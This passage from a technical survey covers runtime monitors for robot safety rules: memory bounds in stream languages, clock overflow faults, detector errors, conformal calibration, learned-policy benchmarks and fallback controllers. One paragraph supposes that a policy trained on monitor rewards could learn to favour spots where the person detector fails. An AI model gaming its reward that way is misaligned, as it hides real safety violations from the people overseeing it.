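The robot rule would fit at 50 Hz, using four processing elements: one each for "always", "eventually" and the arrow, and one to delay p by about 130 steps. At 200 Hz the two-second window alone would take 400 steps, which is too long for the circuit. The circuit is better suited to checking a processor's instructions one by one, since 256 steps at 1.25 GHz last about 205 nanoseconds, a useful span for that job.

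### Deriving a memory bound from the specification

Stream languages let an engineer calculate a monitor's memory before deployment, even for rules that include arithmetic. A specification in Lola, an early stream language, consists of equations that define output streams from input streams. An equation can refer to a value at an earlier or later position in a stream, and the number of positions is called the offset. For example, the robot rule needs the value of p from 125 positions earlier, which is an offset of −125.

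The number of values to keep follows from the offsets. If an output has to wait d steps before the monitor can compute it, and it then uses a value at offset w from its own position, the monitor must keep

d − w + 1

values of that stream. For p at offset −125 with no waiting, this gives 126, the present value and the 125 before it. The largest such number over all uses of a stream sets its memory requirement. As *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020) explains, multiplying that requirement by the size of one value gives the bytes to reserve.

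RTLola extends Lola to inputs that arrive at different rates. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Two Ways to See the Future*, add future offsets to it and call a specification efficiently monitorable if its memory bound is finite. Their analysis treats specifications in three ways:

| Specification | Result |
|---|---|
| The value 2 seconds later, on a 50 Hz stream | 101 values |
| The value 0.03 seconds later, on a 50 Hz stream | rejected, since no sample falls there |
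| A stream whose present value depends on itself | rejected |
| "Reach the target altitude before the next take-off" | accepted, but with no finite bound |
| A once-a-second output that uses a value still waiting for the next altimeter reading | accepted, but with no finite bound |

The last row describes a realistic failure, in which the altimeter stops sending and another unfinished output joins the queue every second. In tests of the take-off rule on three drone flights, memory dropped back whenever the drone took off or reached its target altitude. Baumeister and colleagues conclude that memory is effectively bounded in practice, but that bound depends on how the drone behaves. If the drone hovers below its target altitude for an hour, the monitor's memory keeps growing throughout.

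They also compared future and past versions of a rule with a finite bound, which requires a drone outside its permitted area to be back in that area two seconds later. The two versions used almost the same memory. The future version took up to 13.5% longer as the offset increased, because the monitor kept revisiting unfinished values. However, it reported each violation with the time the drone had left the area.

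Other restrictions keep the size of stored data predictable. According to *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), every RTLola type has a fixed size, so a stream cannot hold a growing set of parcel numbers. RTLola also allows sliding windows only in streams that it evaluates at a fixed frequency. A two-second average of the robot's speed, updated once a second, therefore needs only two partial results, each a sum and a count, however many samples arrive.

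In Striver, a stream language for events at irregular times, a reference to the previous event requires one stored value, but a rule about everything in the last two seconds requires a limit on the event rate to bound its memory. Copilot, which NASA researchers use to generate monitors in C, avoids the need for this limit by working in regular steps. A Copilot program can use past values only through buffers whose length is written in the program, so the compiler knows their size.

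### R2U2 on a microcontroller

R2U2 is a monitor for spacecraft, drones and other embedded systems. It is one fixed program that loads specifications as data, whereas Copilot compiles a new program for each specification. Its logic is a form of MTL in which every interval has an upper limit and is measured in whole time steps, so it cannot express "the robot eventually docks" unless the rule sets a deadline. The robot rule needs no outer "always" because R2U2 gives a verdict for every sample.

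R2U2 stores the results of each subformula in a queue, where they wait for the other input of the same operator. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, give the size of this queue as

max(longest delay of the other input − shortest delay of this one, 0) + 1

In the robot rule, a result for p can wait 125 steps for the result from the other side of the arrow, so p's queue needs 126 entries. R2U2 merges consecutive equal results into one entry, which usually leaves most of the queue empty, but it still reserves memory for all 126 entries.

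"Until" and "since" have slightly different meanings in this logic than usual. In s S[2,3] p, the requirement that the robot be slow applies only to the window from three to two samples ago. A fast sample just before the present therefore has no effect, though it would make the formula false under the usual definition. A team that copies such a rule from another tool must recheck it.

The paper describes a rewrite of R2U2 in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Aurandt and colleagues compared it with the earlier C version on four sets of rules, including a set of 22 for the power system of a small satellite and a set of 16 for the air brakes of a sounding rocket. The queues took between a third and two thirds of their previous memory. Part of this saving came from fixing a bug in the earlier algorithm that made a queue with one entry always appear empty when read. The C version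 had hidden this and related errors by adding two spare entries to every queue.

The new version also ran on a microcontroller with 48 kB of working memory and a 48 MHz clock. The satellite's 22 rules took 5.4 milliseconds per step on average, and the slowest set, 35 random past-time rules, took 8.0. Both averages are well within 20 milliseconds, but they don't guarantee that every step finishes in time.

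### Failures that appear only after days

A million steps at 50 Hz take about five and a half hours, so benchmarks of this length cannot reveal faults that appear after days of operation. Many of these faults come from how a program stores time, and they can occur even when its algorithm needs only bounded memory.

A 32-bit counter of milliseconds returns to zero after 2^32 milliseconds, or 49.7 days. Suppose that 296 milliseconds before then, a person comes near. The program adds 500 to the current time to get the deadline for slowing down, and the sum wraps around to 204. At the next sample the clock still shows more than four billion, which is greater than 204, so the monitor raises a false alarm. If the program stores the deadline in a wider number, the 32-bit clock never reaches it, and the monitor misses any violation.

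Subtracting the start time from the current time, with the result also wrapping at 2^32, gives the correct 500 milliseconds. This works only for gaps shorter than 49.7 days. If nobody comes near for 49.7 days in a quiet aisle, the difference returns to zero, as if a person had just been there.

Using a different time unit only changes when a time-stamp overflows. Basin and colleagues assume that 32-bit time-stamps in seconds will last another twenty years. Unix time stored as a signed 32-bit number overflows in January 2038. Reelay's discrete-time method uses a global step counter, which at 50 Hz would wrap after 2.7 years if it had 32 bits.

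Floating-point clocks fail sooner because they lose resolution as the time grows. A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Once the clock reaches 262,144 seconds, just over three days, the gap is 0.031 seconds. Samples taken 0.02 seconds apart then sometimes get the same time-stamp, and a monitor that requires strictly increasing times can no longer process them correctly.

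A program that adds 0.02 to such a clock at every sample has a worse problem, because it rounds every addition:

| Clock reading | Time added per sample | Real length of the half-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 days | 0.016 s | 0.64 s |
| 3 to 6 days | 0.031 s | 0.32 s |
| over 6 days | 0 | never ends |

The monitor first allows the robot too much time to slow down, then too little, and finally stops detecting missed deadlines. A robot that restarts every morning never reaches these limits, but a test can reach them quickly by starting the clock just below each one.

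Memory can also fill up outside the monitoring algorithm. If the connection to the safety supervisor fails and the program keeps every undelivered verdict, 50 verdicts a second at 16 bytes each fill 48 kB in about a minute. Logs grow more slowly if the program writes an entry only when something changes, but they still grow for as long as the robot runs. In Ulus's benchmarks, this reduced a million steps to between 4,000 and 487,000 entries.

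### Relative time and fixed storage

The 137-bit monitor avoids the clock problems because its shift register and saturating counters store how many samples ago something happened, rather than when it happened. A person who was nearby 49.7 days ago is therefore never mistaken for one who has just arrived. Each counter's maximum only has to exceed the longest time limit it checks. When events arrive at irregular intervals, the program can use integer timestamps, add the time since the previous event to each stored age, and cap each age at a similar maximum.

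Saturation also helps with sensor arithmetic. While verifying the Rust version of R2U2, Aurandt and colleagues found several places where adding or multiplying measurements could exceed the largest number that fits. Rust's release builds wrap such results around by default, so a very large value can turn negative and pass a test like "below 0.3". The team replaced these operations with ones that stop at the largest or smallest possible value and set a warning flag. The *r2u2_core* page on Docs.rs lists a function for reading an overflow error, which a robot's software could check before relying on a verdict.

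Static allocation, which reserves all memory before the run, prevents a monitor from running out of memory during the run. According to its documentation, R2U2 fixes the limits on its arrays at compile time, and a specification that loads will not run out of memory. However, engineers must tune these limits by hand. The C version allows 256 input signals and 256 temporal instructions by default, according to R2U2's list of settings, and a larger specification requires a new build.

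The memory for undelivered verdicts also needs a fixed limit, and the engineer has to decide what to drop when it is full. If the supervisor stops the robot at any violation, the monitor needs to keep only the time of the first undelivered violation and a saturating count of later ones.

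## What changes when the controller or its perception is learned?

The warehouse monitor's 137 bits of memory depend only on the rule's time limits and the sampling rate. An engineer can replace a hand-written controller with a neural network, or retrain the network every night, without changing that number. The bound holds for every sequence of p and s, including those that a badly trained policy produces. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same separation between monitor and controller when it scores robot policies before and after further training with one unchanged set of monitors.

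Unlike a learned controller, learned perception supplies the monitor's input. Formal methods assume a labelling function, which Manganaris and colleagues define as a map from each state to the propositions true in it. With a laser scanner, the labelling function for p only compares a distance with 1.5 m, but with cameras it includes a trained detector that is sometimes wrong. The monitor's verdict is then correct for the propositions it received but may be wrong about what happened in the warehouse.

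The detector also needs its own memory. The amount is fixed if the detector reads a fixed number of recent frames. If it stores the identity of everyone it has ever tracked, the memory can grow for as long as the robot works, just as it can for the rule about parcel numbers.

### Three missed frames

In the violating run from the first worked example, the robot broke the rule only for the samples at 1.36, 1.38 and 1.40 s. If the detector misses the person in those three frames, the monitor reports that the rule holds. A false detection can do the opposite to the compliant run:

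| Robot slow | Person really near | Detector output | Correct verdict | Monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 to 3.34 s | 1.00 to 1.40 s | 1.00 to 1.34 s | violated | holds |
| 1.30 to 3.48 s | 1.00 to 1.40 s | 1.00 to 1.40 s, and 1.50 s | holds | violated |

A detector that runs at 50 frames per second and gets one frame in a thousand wrong makes about 1,440 errors in an eight-hour shift. Errors are most dangerous when the same detector feeds both the controller and the monitor, because if it misses a person completely, the robot doesn't brake and the monitor raises no alarm. Giving the monitor a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, avoids this shared failure.

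In the robot rule, missing a person can only hide a violation, and detecting a person who isn't there can only cause a false alarm. The effects are reversed for s, where wrongly reporting "slow" can hide a violation. A cautious team can therefore tune the detector to report too many people rather than too few.

That tuning can make the monitor miss events if a proposition appears both plain and negated. The version of the rule that applies only to arrivals uses the condition "a person is near, and one sample ago nobody was". If the detector mistakes a coat stand beside the robot for a person all day, this condition is never true, and the monitor misses every real arrival.

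If the detector takes 100 ms to process a frame and the monitor treats each result as current, the monitor records every arrival 100 ms late and allows the robot 0.6 seconds to slow down. Matching each result with the speed measured when the camera took the frame corrects this. The 137-bit monitor already delays p by 125 samples, so a constant detector delay of five samples shortens the shift register to 120 bits.

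Faults can also occur between the detector and the monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, define four such faults, in which the channel loses an observation, replaces it with another, swaps two neighbours or repeats one. For rules without time limits, they examine which properties are immune to which faults. "The speed never exceeds 2 m/s" is immune to swaps and repeats, because neither changes which speeds occur. The robot monitor is not immune to them, because it measures time by counting samples. If a camera freezes on an empty aisle and keeps sending the same frame, the monitor never receives another p. Time-stamps from the camera would reveal the fault.

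### Putting a bound on perception errors

Hoxha and colleagues provide a monitor with error bounds for quantities that a network estimates from images. Their robot crosses a junction with three pedestrians, and the network estimates seven quantities, such as clearance, from 64-by-64-pixel overhead images. They calibrate the estimates with conformal prediction, which measures errors on held-out runs and derives a margin that will cover future errors with a chosen probability, here 90%. The monitor subtracts this margin from its result and certifies the robot as safe only if the remainder is positive.

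One design estimates the seven current values at each step and keeps the last 17 steps in a buffer, which takes 119 numbers. Another directly estimates the minimum and maximum of each quantity over five windows, which takes 70 numbers and no buffer. It works from the last four frames, even for the 17-step window, so it replaces stored history with a learned guess about the past.

For "the margin in front has stayed positive", the calibrated margins were:

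| Window | Buffer of current values | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 5 steps | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 17 steps | 2.25 | 0.56 |

The buffer does worse on long windows because its margin must cover the largest error at any step in the window. On the longest window, the buffer certified 60% of moments as safe and the direct estimate certified 87%, although every moment was safe.

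The 90% guarantee still allows many unsafe moments to be certified as safe. Hoxha and colleagues also tested both designs on recorded traffic from Waymo, a self-driving car company, using images drawn from the recorded positions. For one safety rule, 96% of moments were truly safe. The direct design's safety certificates were correct 98.5% of the time, but it also certified 32% of the unsafe moments as safe. These mistakes barely affected the overall accuracy because unsafe moments were so rare.

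A stricter calibration covers all moments of a run at once, again with 90% probability. It produced no false certificates in the tests, but it certified only 52% of moments for this rule, compared with 85% under the less strict calibration. A safety team should check the error rate on unsafe moments before choosing between the two calibrations.

Both guarantees assume that calibration runs and later runs come from the same distribution. Retraining the controller can break this assumption, for example if the new policy passes people more closely or approaches them from other angles. The monitor's logic and memory stay the same, but the team has to recalibrate the detector.

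### Rules about what a scene looks like

Some conditions, such as "the gripper is holding the object", are hard to reduce to a measured quantity. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, propose using reference images to specify such conditions. A pretrained vision network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and similar scenes tend to have embeddings that are close together. A predicate in Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) consists of a set of target embeddings, a distance function, a way to combine the distances to several targets, a threshold ε, and a comparison such as "at most".

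In their example, the target images show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance to the nearest target is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the predicate holds in the first three frames and fails in the fourth, when the gripper has grasped the object. "Always not grasped" therefore fails at the fourth frame.

The threshold decides what the predicate means, and Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to set it from labelled runs. One maximises the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported frames that are correct) and recall (the share of true frames that the monitor reports). The other uses conformal prediction to limit missed frames:

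1. In each calibration run, take the frames in which the condition truly holds and record the largest distance among them. A smaller threshold would miss at least one of these frames.
2. Sort the recorded distances from all n runs.
3. Use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

With 40 runs and α = 0.1, k is 37. The monitor then has at least a 90% chance of detecting every true frame in a new run from the same distribution. The guarantee does not limit false detections. It also applies to whole runs, so if each encounter with a person counted as one run, up to 10% of encounters could still contain missed frames.

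The conformal threshold offers a guarantee, but it isn't always the more cautious choice. In the first test, which used 100 simulated runs of a simple car, it raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. But for the obstacle the car had to avoid, recall fell from 0.94 to 0.92. On a simulated grasping task, recall fell from 0.999 to 0.883.

Three further tests used simulated robot arms that stack blocks, sort blocks or move an object past a wall. Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with two methods that detect departures from successful runs. PCA-kmeans measures the distance to clusters of embeddings from those runs, and logpZO fits a probability model to them. The F1 scores were:

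| Task | ETL, best F1 threshold | ETL, conformal threshold | PCA-kmeans | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.852 | 0.844 |
| Sorting | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.585 | 0.534 |
| Pick and place | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.815 | 0.992 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.751 | 0.790 |

ETL's lead is small and disappears with the conformal threshold. Its main advantage is that it can express the order of events. It correctly detected "first grasp, then place" in all 24 test runs of the pick-and-place task.

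On five recordings of real robot arms from the DROID dataset, ETL had a mean F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that judged the same frames. ETL found the right order of events in four of the five recordings. This is weak evidence about current vision-language models, since the one tested dates from 2024 and has only two billion parameters. The correct labels came from the sensor that measures the gripper's opening, so a team with access to that sensor could check this rule without images.

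ETL's operators carry no time intervals, so it cannot express "within half a second". But its predicates produce one bit per frame, which an MTL monitor could read as it reads p and s. A harder problem for the warehouse is that similarity between images is not a distance in metres, so a team would have to find a similarity threshold that happens to separate people at 1.4 m from people at 1.6 m, in every pose and in any light.

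Kapoor and colleagues define their monitor only on finite runs. At each frame, it evaluates the formula as if the run had just ended, which leads to the premature verdicts described earlier. For "eventually reach the goal", the output is negative until the robot arrives, so a supervisor that stopped the robot at every negative output would stop it at the first frame. Because the formulas have no time limits, monitoring them takes little memory. With the register method described earlier, computing the robustness of "first A, then B" requires storing two numbers besides the target embeddings.

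### Tests on learned robot policies

Most recent tests of temporal-logic monitors on learned policies take place in simulation, where propositions come from the simulator's exact state. These tests therefore measure the policy's behavior and leave out perception errors. Peng and colleagues tested vision-language-action models in more than 23,000 runs of 200 household tasks and their variations. Their rules require a condition to hold always, or until something else happens. These are safety properties, and a finite automaton can report each violation at the step where it occurs.

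Between 6% and 21% of the runs that completed the task also violated the safety rule. Models without further training appeared safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but mainly because they often touched nothing. When they did touch a task object, 30% to 54% of runs contained a violation. Training a model called π0.5 on safe demonstrations raised the share of runs in which it touched an object from 41% to 84%, and cut the share of those runs with a violation from 54% to 21%. Over all runs, violations fell only from about 22% to 18%, which hides most of the improvement. A warehouse team that counted violations per shift instead of per encounter would have the same problem.

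*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) computes STL robustness after each run for 24 policies on existing benchmarks. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke a safety rule. To compare violations in different units, it divides the excess over each limit by a fixed scale and caps the result at 1. If the limit and the scale are both 200 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1. Someone has to choose the scale for each rule, as with other scaled forms of robustness. The simulated scenes contain no people, so the benchmark has no equivalent of the warehouse rule.

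*SafeManip* (2026) used similar monitors to test seven policies and found that the most capable were often the least safe per opportunity. According to the paper, the main obstacle to moving such monitors onto real robots is that onboard sensors would have to supply the object positions and contacts that a simulator provides directly. *SENTINEL* (2025), which checks household agents, leaves out timed rules because the simulators lack accurate timing.

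In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a drone policy a timed rule, written as an STL formula, as an extra input. On formulas from its training, the policy satisfied the formula in 82% of runs, compared with 41% for the same model without the formula, and task success fell only from 90.5% to 89%. When they trained a policy to maximise robustness directly, it satisfied the formula in up to 79% of runs but completed only 45% of its tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* that training on robustness cannot guarantee compliance, because training may settle on a poor solution and the policy may later start from an unfamiliar situation.

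The policy receives the formula as input, but 18% of the drone's runs still violated it, so the policy does not replace a monitor. The policy also executes 40 actions at 10 Hz before it observes again. A warehouse robot that worked this way could go four seconds without reacting to a person, but the rule allows only half a second. The monitor could report the violation long before the policy received its next image.

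None of these tests combines a learned policy, learned perception and a deadline. Hoxha and colleagues use timed rules and estimate propositions from images, but a conventional controller steers the robot in their pedestrian test.

### Giving the policy the monitor's state

A policy may need the same memory as the monitor. In the violating run, the robot sped up after 3.34 s, a few samples too early. Nobody was near then, and the current distance and speed did not show how long ago the person had left. The monitor's clocks track this time, so a designer can feed their values to the policy.

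Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, do this during reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards. Their method works as follows:

1. They translate the formula into a timed automaton that can split into copies, each with one clock. When the formula requires two things at once, the automaton splits, and every copy has to succeed.
2. A list stores the clock reading of each copy and its possible locations in the automaton. The policy receives this list together with the sensor data.
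3. Each location carries a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the policy earns a reward in proportion to the total weight on accepting locations.

The maximum total reward is 1, and a policy whose average total reward is 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. However, the list can grow without limit. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore cap it, at 50 entries in their tests, and treat anything that does not fit as a failure, so overflow can only lower a policy's reward.

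The method was tested in five simulated environments, from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a robotic hand. The policy had to visit one region and then another, stay within safe limits and, in the harder version, return to the centre within 30 steps of every visit. The comparison policies received either the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values or the output of a recurrent network, which learns its own summary of the past. Without the 30-step limit, the new method quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100%, and the others did as well in only one environment. With the limit, the others did much worse, while the new method stayed at or near the best possible rate.

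The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the memory, because the comparison policies also received a different reward, based on robustness. The list is larger than the test rule requires. A single return to the centre satisfies the rule for every earlier visit, so one clock is enough, as it was for the lamp that must come on within d seconds. That clock fits in 5 bits when the limit is 30 steps. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest merging entries into intervals, which would recover part of this saving.

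Training on the monitor's output is also risky when a learned detector supplies the propositions. Runs in which the detector misses a person earn full reward, so the policy could learn to favour places where the detector performs badly. Computing rewards from the simulator's true state avoids this, and using a separate sensor for the final safety monitor provides a check that training has not influenced.

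### Signals that flicker

A learned policy's commands can vary slightly from one step to the next. If the robot aims for 0.29 m/s and its speed fluctuates by 0.02 m/s, s can switch between true and false many times a second. Each sample above 0.3 m/s interrupts the two-second slow stretch, so the alarms that follow are correct. Training the policy to aim for a lower speed fixes the problem.

Flicker can increase the memory used by monitors that store an entry for each change, but not by the 137-bit monitor, whose size is fixed. In an example from Bozkurt and colleagues, a signal near the edge of its target region added two entries in two steps without leaving the region, because their method allows for measurement noise. Event-driven monitors have the same weakness, since they rely on bounded variability, which requires a limit on changes that no policy can exceed.

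An engineer can use two thresholds to limit how often s changes, based on what the motors can do rather than on the policy. For example, s could become true when the speed falls below 0.25 m/s and false again only when it reaches 0.3 m/s, so the speed must move by 0.05 m/s between changes. If the robot cannot accelerate or brake faster than 1 m/s², this takes at least 0.05 seconds, so s changes at most about 20 times a second. Retraining the policy cannot raise this limit. The monitor also never treats the robot as slow at 0.3 m/s or more, so the second threshold can add false alarms but cannot cause missed violations. With a single threshold, limited acceleration would not limit how often s changes, because tiny wobbles in speed can cross the threshold any number of times.

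### What happens between samples

Sampling at 50 Hz limits p and s to 50 changes a second each, but it can miss short events. For example, the speed might be 0.29 m/s at two successive samples and 0.31 m/s halfway between them. The samples can then show an unbroken two-second slow stretch even though the speed briefly rose too high to count as slow.

The opposite error is also possible. A robot that is slow from exactly 1.31 to 3.31 s has been slow for two seconds. But the samples in that period run only from 1.32 to 3.30 s, so the monitor counts 100 slow samples instead of the required 101.

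*A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (Furia and Rossi, 2009) studies how well sampled sequences capture the meaning of MTL formulas on continuous signals. Its main results cover only formulas that do not nest temporal operators, so they do not cover the robot rule. For a single rule, limits on how fast the signals can change are enough to work out by hand when samples capture the rule's meaning.

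Suppose the robot's speed changes by at most 3 m/s² and its distance to the nearest person by at most 3 m/s. Between two samples, the speed can rise for 10 ms and fall for 10 ms, so it can exceed the higher sample by at most 0.03 m/s. Every moment is also within 10 ms of a sample, so the distance at that sample differs by at most 0.03 m. With time counted in samples, the following stricter rule allows for both:

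G(d < 1.53 → F[0,24] G[0,101] v < 0.27)

The deadline is one sample shorter because a person may come near up to 10 ms before the sample that records it. The slow stretch is one sample longer because the person may also come near just after a sample. If the samples satisfy this rule, the continuous signal satisfies the original one. The horizon is still 24 + 101 = 125 samples and the two counters keep their sizes, so the monitor still needs 137 bits.

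A violation of the stricter rule does not prove that the robot broke the original one. For that, the monitor can check a looser rule, with the original thresholds and 99 in place of 100:

G(d < 1.5 → F[0,25] G[0,99] v < 0.3)

If a continuous signal satisfies the original rule, its samples satisfy the looser rule, so any samples that violate the looser rule show that the signal violated the original. If the samples satisfy the looser rule but not the stricter one, they are not enough to determine whether the signal satisfied the original, and a cautious supervisor would treat the run as a violation.

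These conditions assume exact measurements. If the sensors have known maximum errors, the engineer can widen the thresholds by the same amounts. This doesn't help when a person steps out from behind a shelf, because the distance to the nearest visible person can jump by several metres between two frames.

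## Can a monitor warn early enough to prevent a violation?

A correct alarm can come too late to be useful. If a person comes near and the robot does not slow down, a violation is not certain until the deadline, half a second later. Suppose the robot is moving at 0.8 m/s and needs 0.4 s of full braking to get below 0.3 m/s. To meet the deadline, it must start braking within 0.1 s of the person's arrival, which is five samples at 50 Hz. A detector that takes 0.1 s to process each camera frame would use up all that time.

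The alarm is late because the monitor reads only p and s, and under the rule, a robot moving at 0.8 m/s could still be slow one sample later. To prevent violations, a monitor needs a forecast of the robot's behavior or a model of its braking ability, and something must act on the warning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A warning sounded in the cockpit, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond.

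### Forecasting the rest of the horizon

A predictive monitor uses a model, often a recurrent network, to forecast the signals over the rest of the formula's horizon. It appends the forecast to the recorded samples and evaluates the formula on the combined trace. If a person is already near, the monitor needs 125 forecast samples of speed to evaluate the robot rule. To warn before anyone comes within 1.5 m, it must also forecast distance.

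Suppose a person comes near at 1.00 s. At 1.04 s the model forecasts that the speed will fall to 0.25 m/s by 1.50 s and stay there for two seconds. The requirement then has a predicted robustness, or margin, of 0.05. If the real speed is 0.05 m/s higher than forecast, the robot violates the requirement, so the monitor has to allow for the usual forecast error.

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, derive this allowance from recorded runs, without assuming anything about how the errors are distributed. Their direct method works like this, where δ is the failure probability that the team accepts:

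1. Record runs of the system and divide them into a training set and a calibration set of K runs.
2. Train the predictor on the training set.
3. Stop each calibration run at the moment of interest, forecast the rest, and compute the predicted robustness.
4. Subtract the robustness that the run really had. The result is the run's score, which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic.
5. Sort the scores and let C be the one with rank (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If this rank is greater than K, C is infinite.
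6. During operation, accept the forecast only if its predicted robustness is greater than C.

The guarantee is

P(true robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C) ≥ 1 − δ

With 200 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 191st smallest score. The score of a new run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 201 possible ranks, so it is at most C with probability at least 191/201, just over 95%. In the example, a predicted robustness of 0.05 passes if C is 0.03 but not if C is 0.08.

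Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which puts a margin around every forecast state. It shows which part of a rule is at risk, but divides δ among all the forecast steps. For 125 steps and δ = 0.05, it needs at least 2,499 calibration runs, while the direct method needs 19. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) avoids this division by calibrating on the largest scaled error in each run.

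### What the margin guarantees

Lindemann and colleagues tested the direct method on two neural-network controllers that steer a simulated car round a long bend. One rule, which has the same form as the warehouse rule, applies whenever the car is at least 1.25 m from the centre of its lane. Within 5 seconds, the car must begin a 5-second stretch no more than 1.25 m from the centre. For each controller, they used 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs, with δ = 0.05. The margin held in 98 test runs for one controller and 92 for the other. With so few test runs, chance alone could explain the lower figure.

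The rule that a passing forecast implies compliance reportedly held in 99 and 98 of the runs. Both counts include every run whose forecast did not pass, whether or not the run complied, so they don't show how many violations the monitor would have caught.

As with perception errors, the guarantee does not limit the share of violations that the monitor misses. If only 2% of encounters with people would end in a violation, a monitor that passed every forecast would satisfy a 5% limit without ever warning. The team must therefore set δ well below the violation rate or calibrate on violating runs alone. With 19 violating runs, the monitor can warn whenever the predicted robustness is no higher than the highest value predicted for any of those runs. It then catches a new violating run of the same kind with probability at least 95%, but its false alarms have no guaranteed limit.

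In the car tests, the monitor made one forecast per run, at a moment fixed in advance. The warehouse monitor would make a new forecast at every sample, and a margin that holds with 95% probability at each moment can fail at some point in far more than 5% of encounters. The stricter calibration by Hoxha and colleagues avoids this by covering every moment of an episode. But an eight-hour shift has no natural episodes, so the team would have to divide it into encounters, and two encounters with the same person in the same aisle are not independent.

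The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, but a robot normally keeps one set for a long time. With 200 calibration runs, its actual failure rate will usually be between about 2% and 8%.

### When the site or the controller changes

Like the calibrated detector, a calibrated forecast loses its guarantee if later runs differ from the calibration runs, for example after the team retrains the controller. Wang, Li and colleagues say in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) that such differences are frequent in real settings. In a warehouse, new shelving changes how people approach the robot, and heavier loads make it take longer to stop. Manganaris and colleagues point out that learned policies generalise poorly outside their training conditions, so a new site can also change how the controller behaves.

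Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues widen the margin to cover a limited change. One way to measure the change is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, the rank in step 5 becomes (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up. For δ = 0.05:

| Change ε | Score used, out of 200 | Fewest calibration runs |
|---|---|---|
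| 0 | 191st | 19 |
| 0.02 | 195th | 33 |
| 0.04 | 199th | 99 |
| 0.05 or more | none | no number is enough |

Once ε reaches δ, the margin is infinite and no forecast can pass.

Small physical changes can produce a large ε. In one example, the standard deviation of random noise in an aircraft's recorded height rose from 3 feet during calibration to 3.5 feet afterwards, and Zhao and colleagues used an ε of 0.142. Only the wider margin reached the 80% target. In another test, a simulated robot arm must move slowly near a human inspector, and the change shifts the box's possible starting positions, a square 20 cm wide, by 1 cm along each axis. The distributions of starting positions then differ by almost 0.1 in total variation. The forecast errors may differ by less, but someone has to measure them.

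The researchers estimated ε for the arm from 800 runs under each condition. A warehouse with 800 runs from its new site could recalibrate on them. The wider margin is more useful when there is little new data and the team chooses ε as a safety factor. Wang, Li and colleagues instead use a small set of runs from the new site to estimate how much more likely each kind of run has become, and weight the calibration data accordingly. Weighting cannot help with situations that never occur in the calibration data.

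### Handing control to a fallback

Runtime assurance pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simpler, verified one, and a monitor selects which one to use. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) describes a finite-state monitor that checks whether the proposed command could lead to a bad prefix. If it could, the verified controller takes over.

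The switch has to happen while the fallback can still recover. For the warehouse robot, the fallback could brake fully and then stay below 0.3 m/s. Braking from 0.8 m/s in 0.4 s means losing just over 1.25 m/s every second, which gives these limits:

| Speed when a person comes near | Braking time | Latest moment to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.16 s | 0.34 s |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.40 s | 0.10 s |
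| 0.9 m/s | 0.48 s | 0.02 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.56 s | already too late |

The last row restricts the learned controller before the rule applies. The robot must not drive at 1 m/s where a person could step out from behind a shelf, even if the aisle looks empty.

Before each command, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still meet every open deadline if the learned controller kept control for one more sample. The 137-bit monitor can't make this check in time because its reports come 2.5 seconds late. The six-clock monitor uses at most 42 bits of memory and already measures the time since the arrival of the earliest person still waiting for a slow stretch. The only other inputs it needs for the check are the current speed and a braking model.

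The same check can prevent the robot from speeding up too soon. In the violating run from the first worked example, the robot became fast at 3.36 s. Keeping it slow for that sample and the next two would have prevented the violation.

Baird and Coogan, in *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*, give a general method for formulas with a finite horizon. At every step, an optimiser does the following:

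1. It takes the command that the learned controller proposes.
2. It searches for a plan of N commands whose first command is as close as possible to the proposal.
3. It accepts only plans that keep the formula true at every step from one horizon ago until near the end of the plan. The plan must also end in a persistently safe set, from which a known strategy can keep the formula true forever.
4. It sends the first command to the motors and discards the rest.

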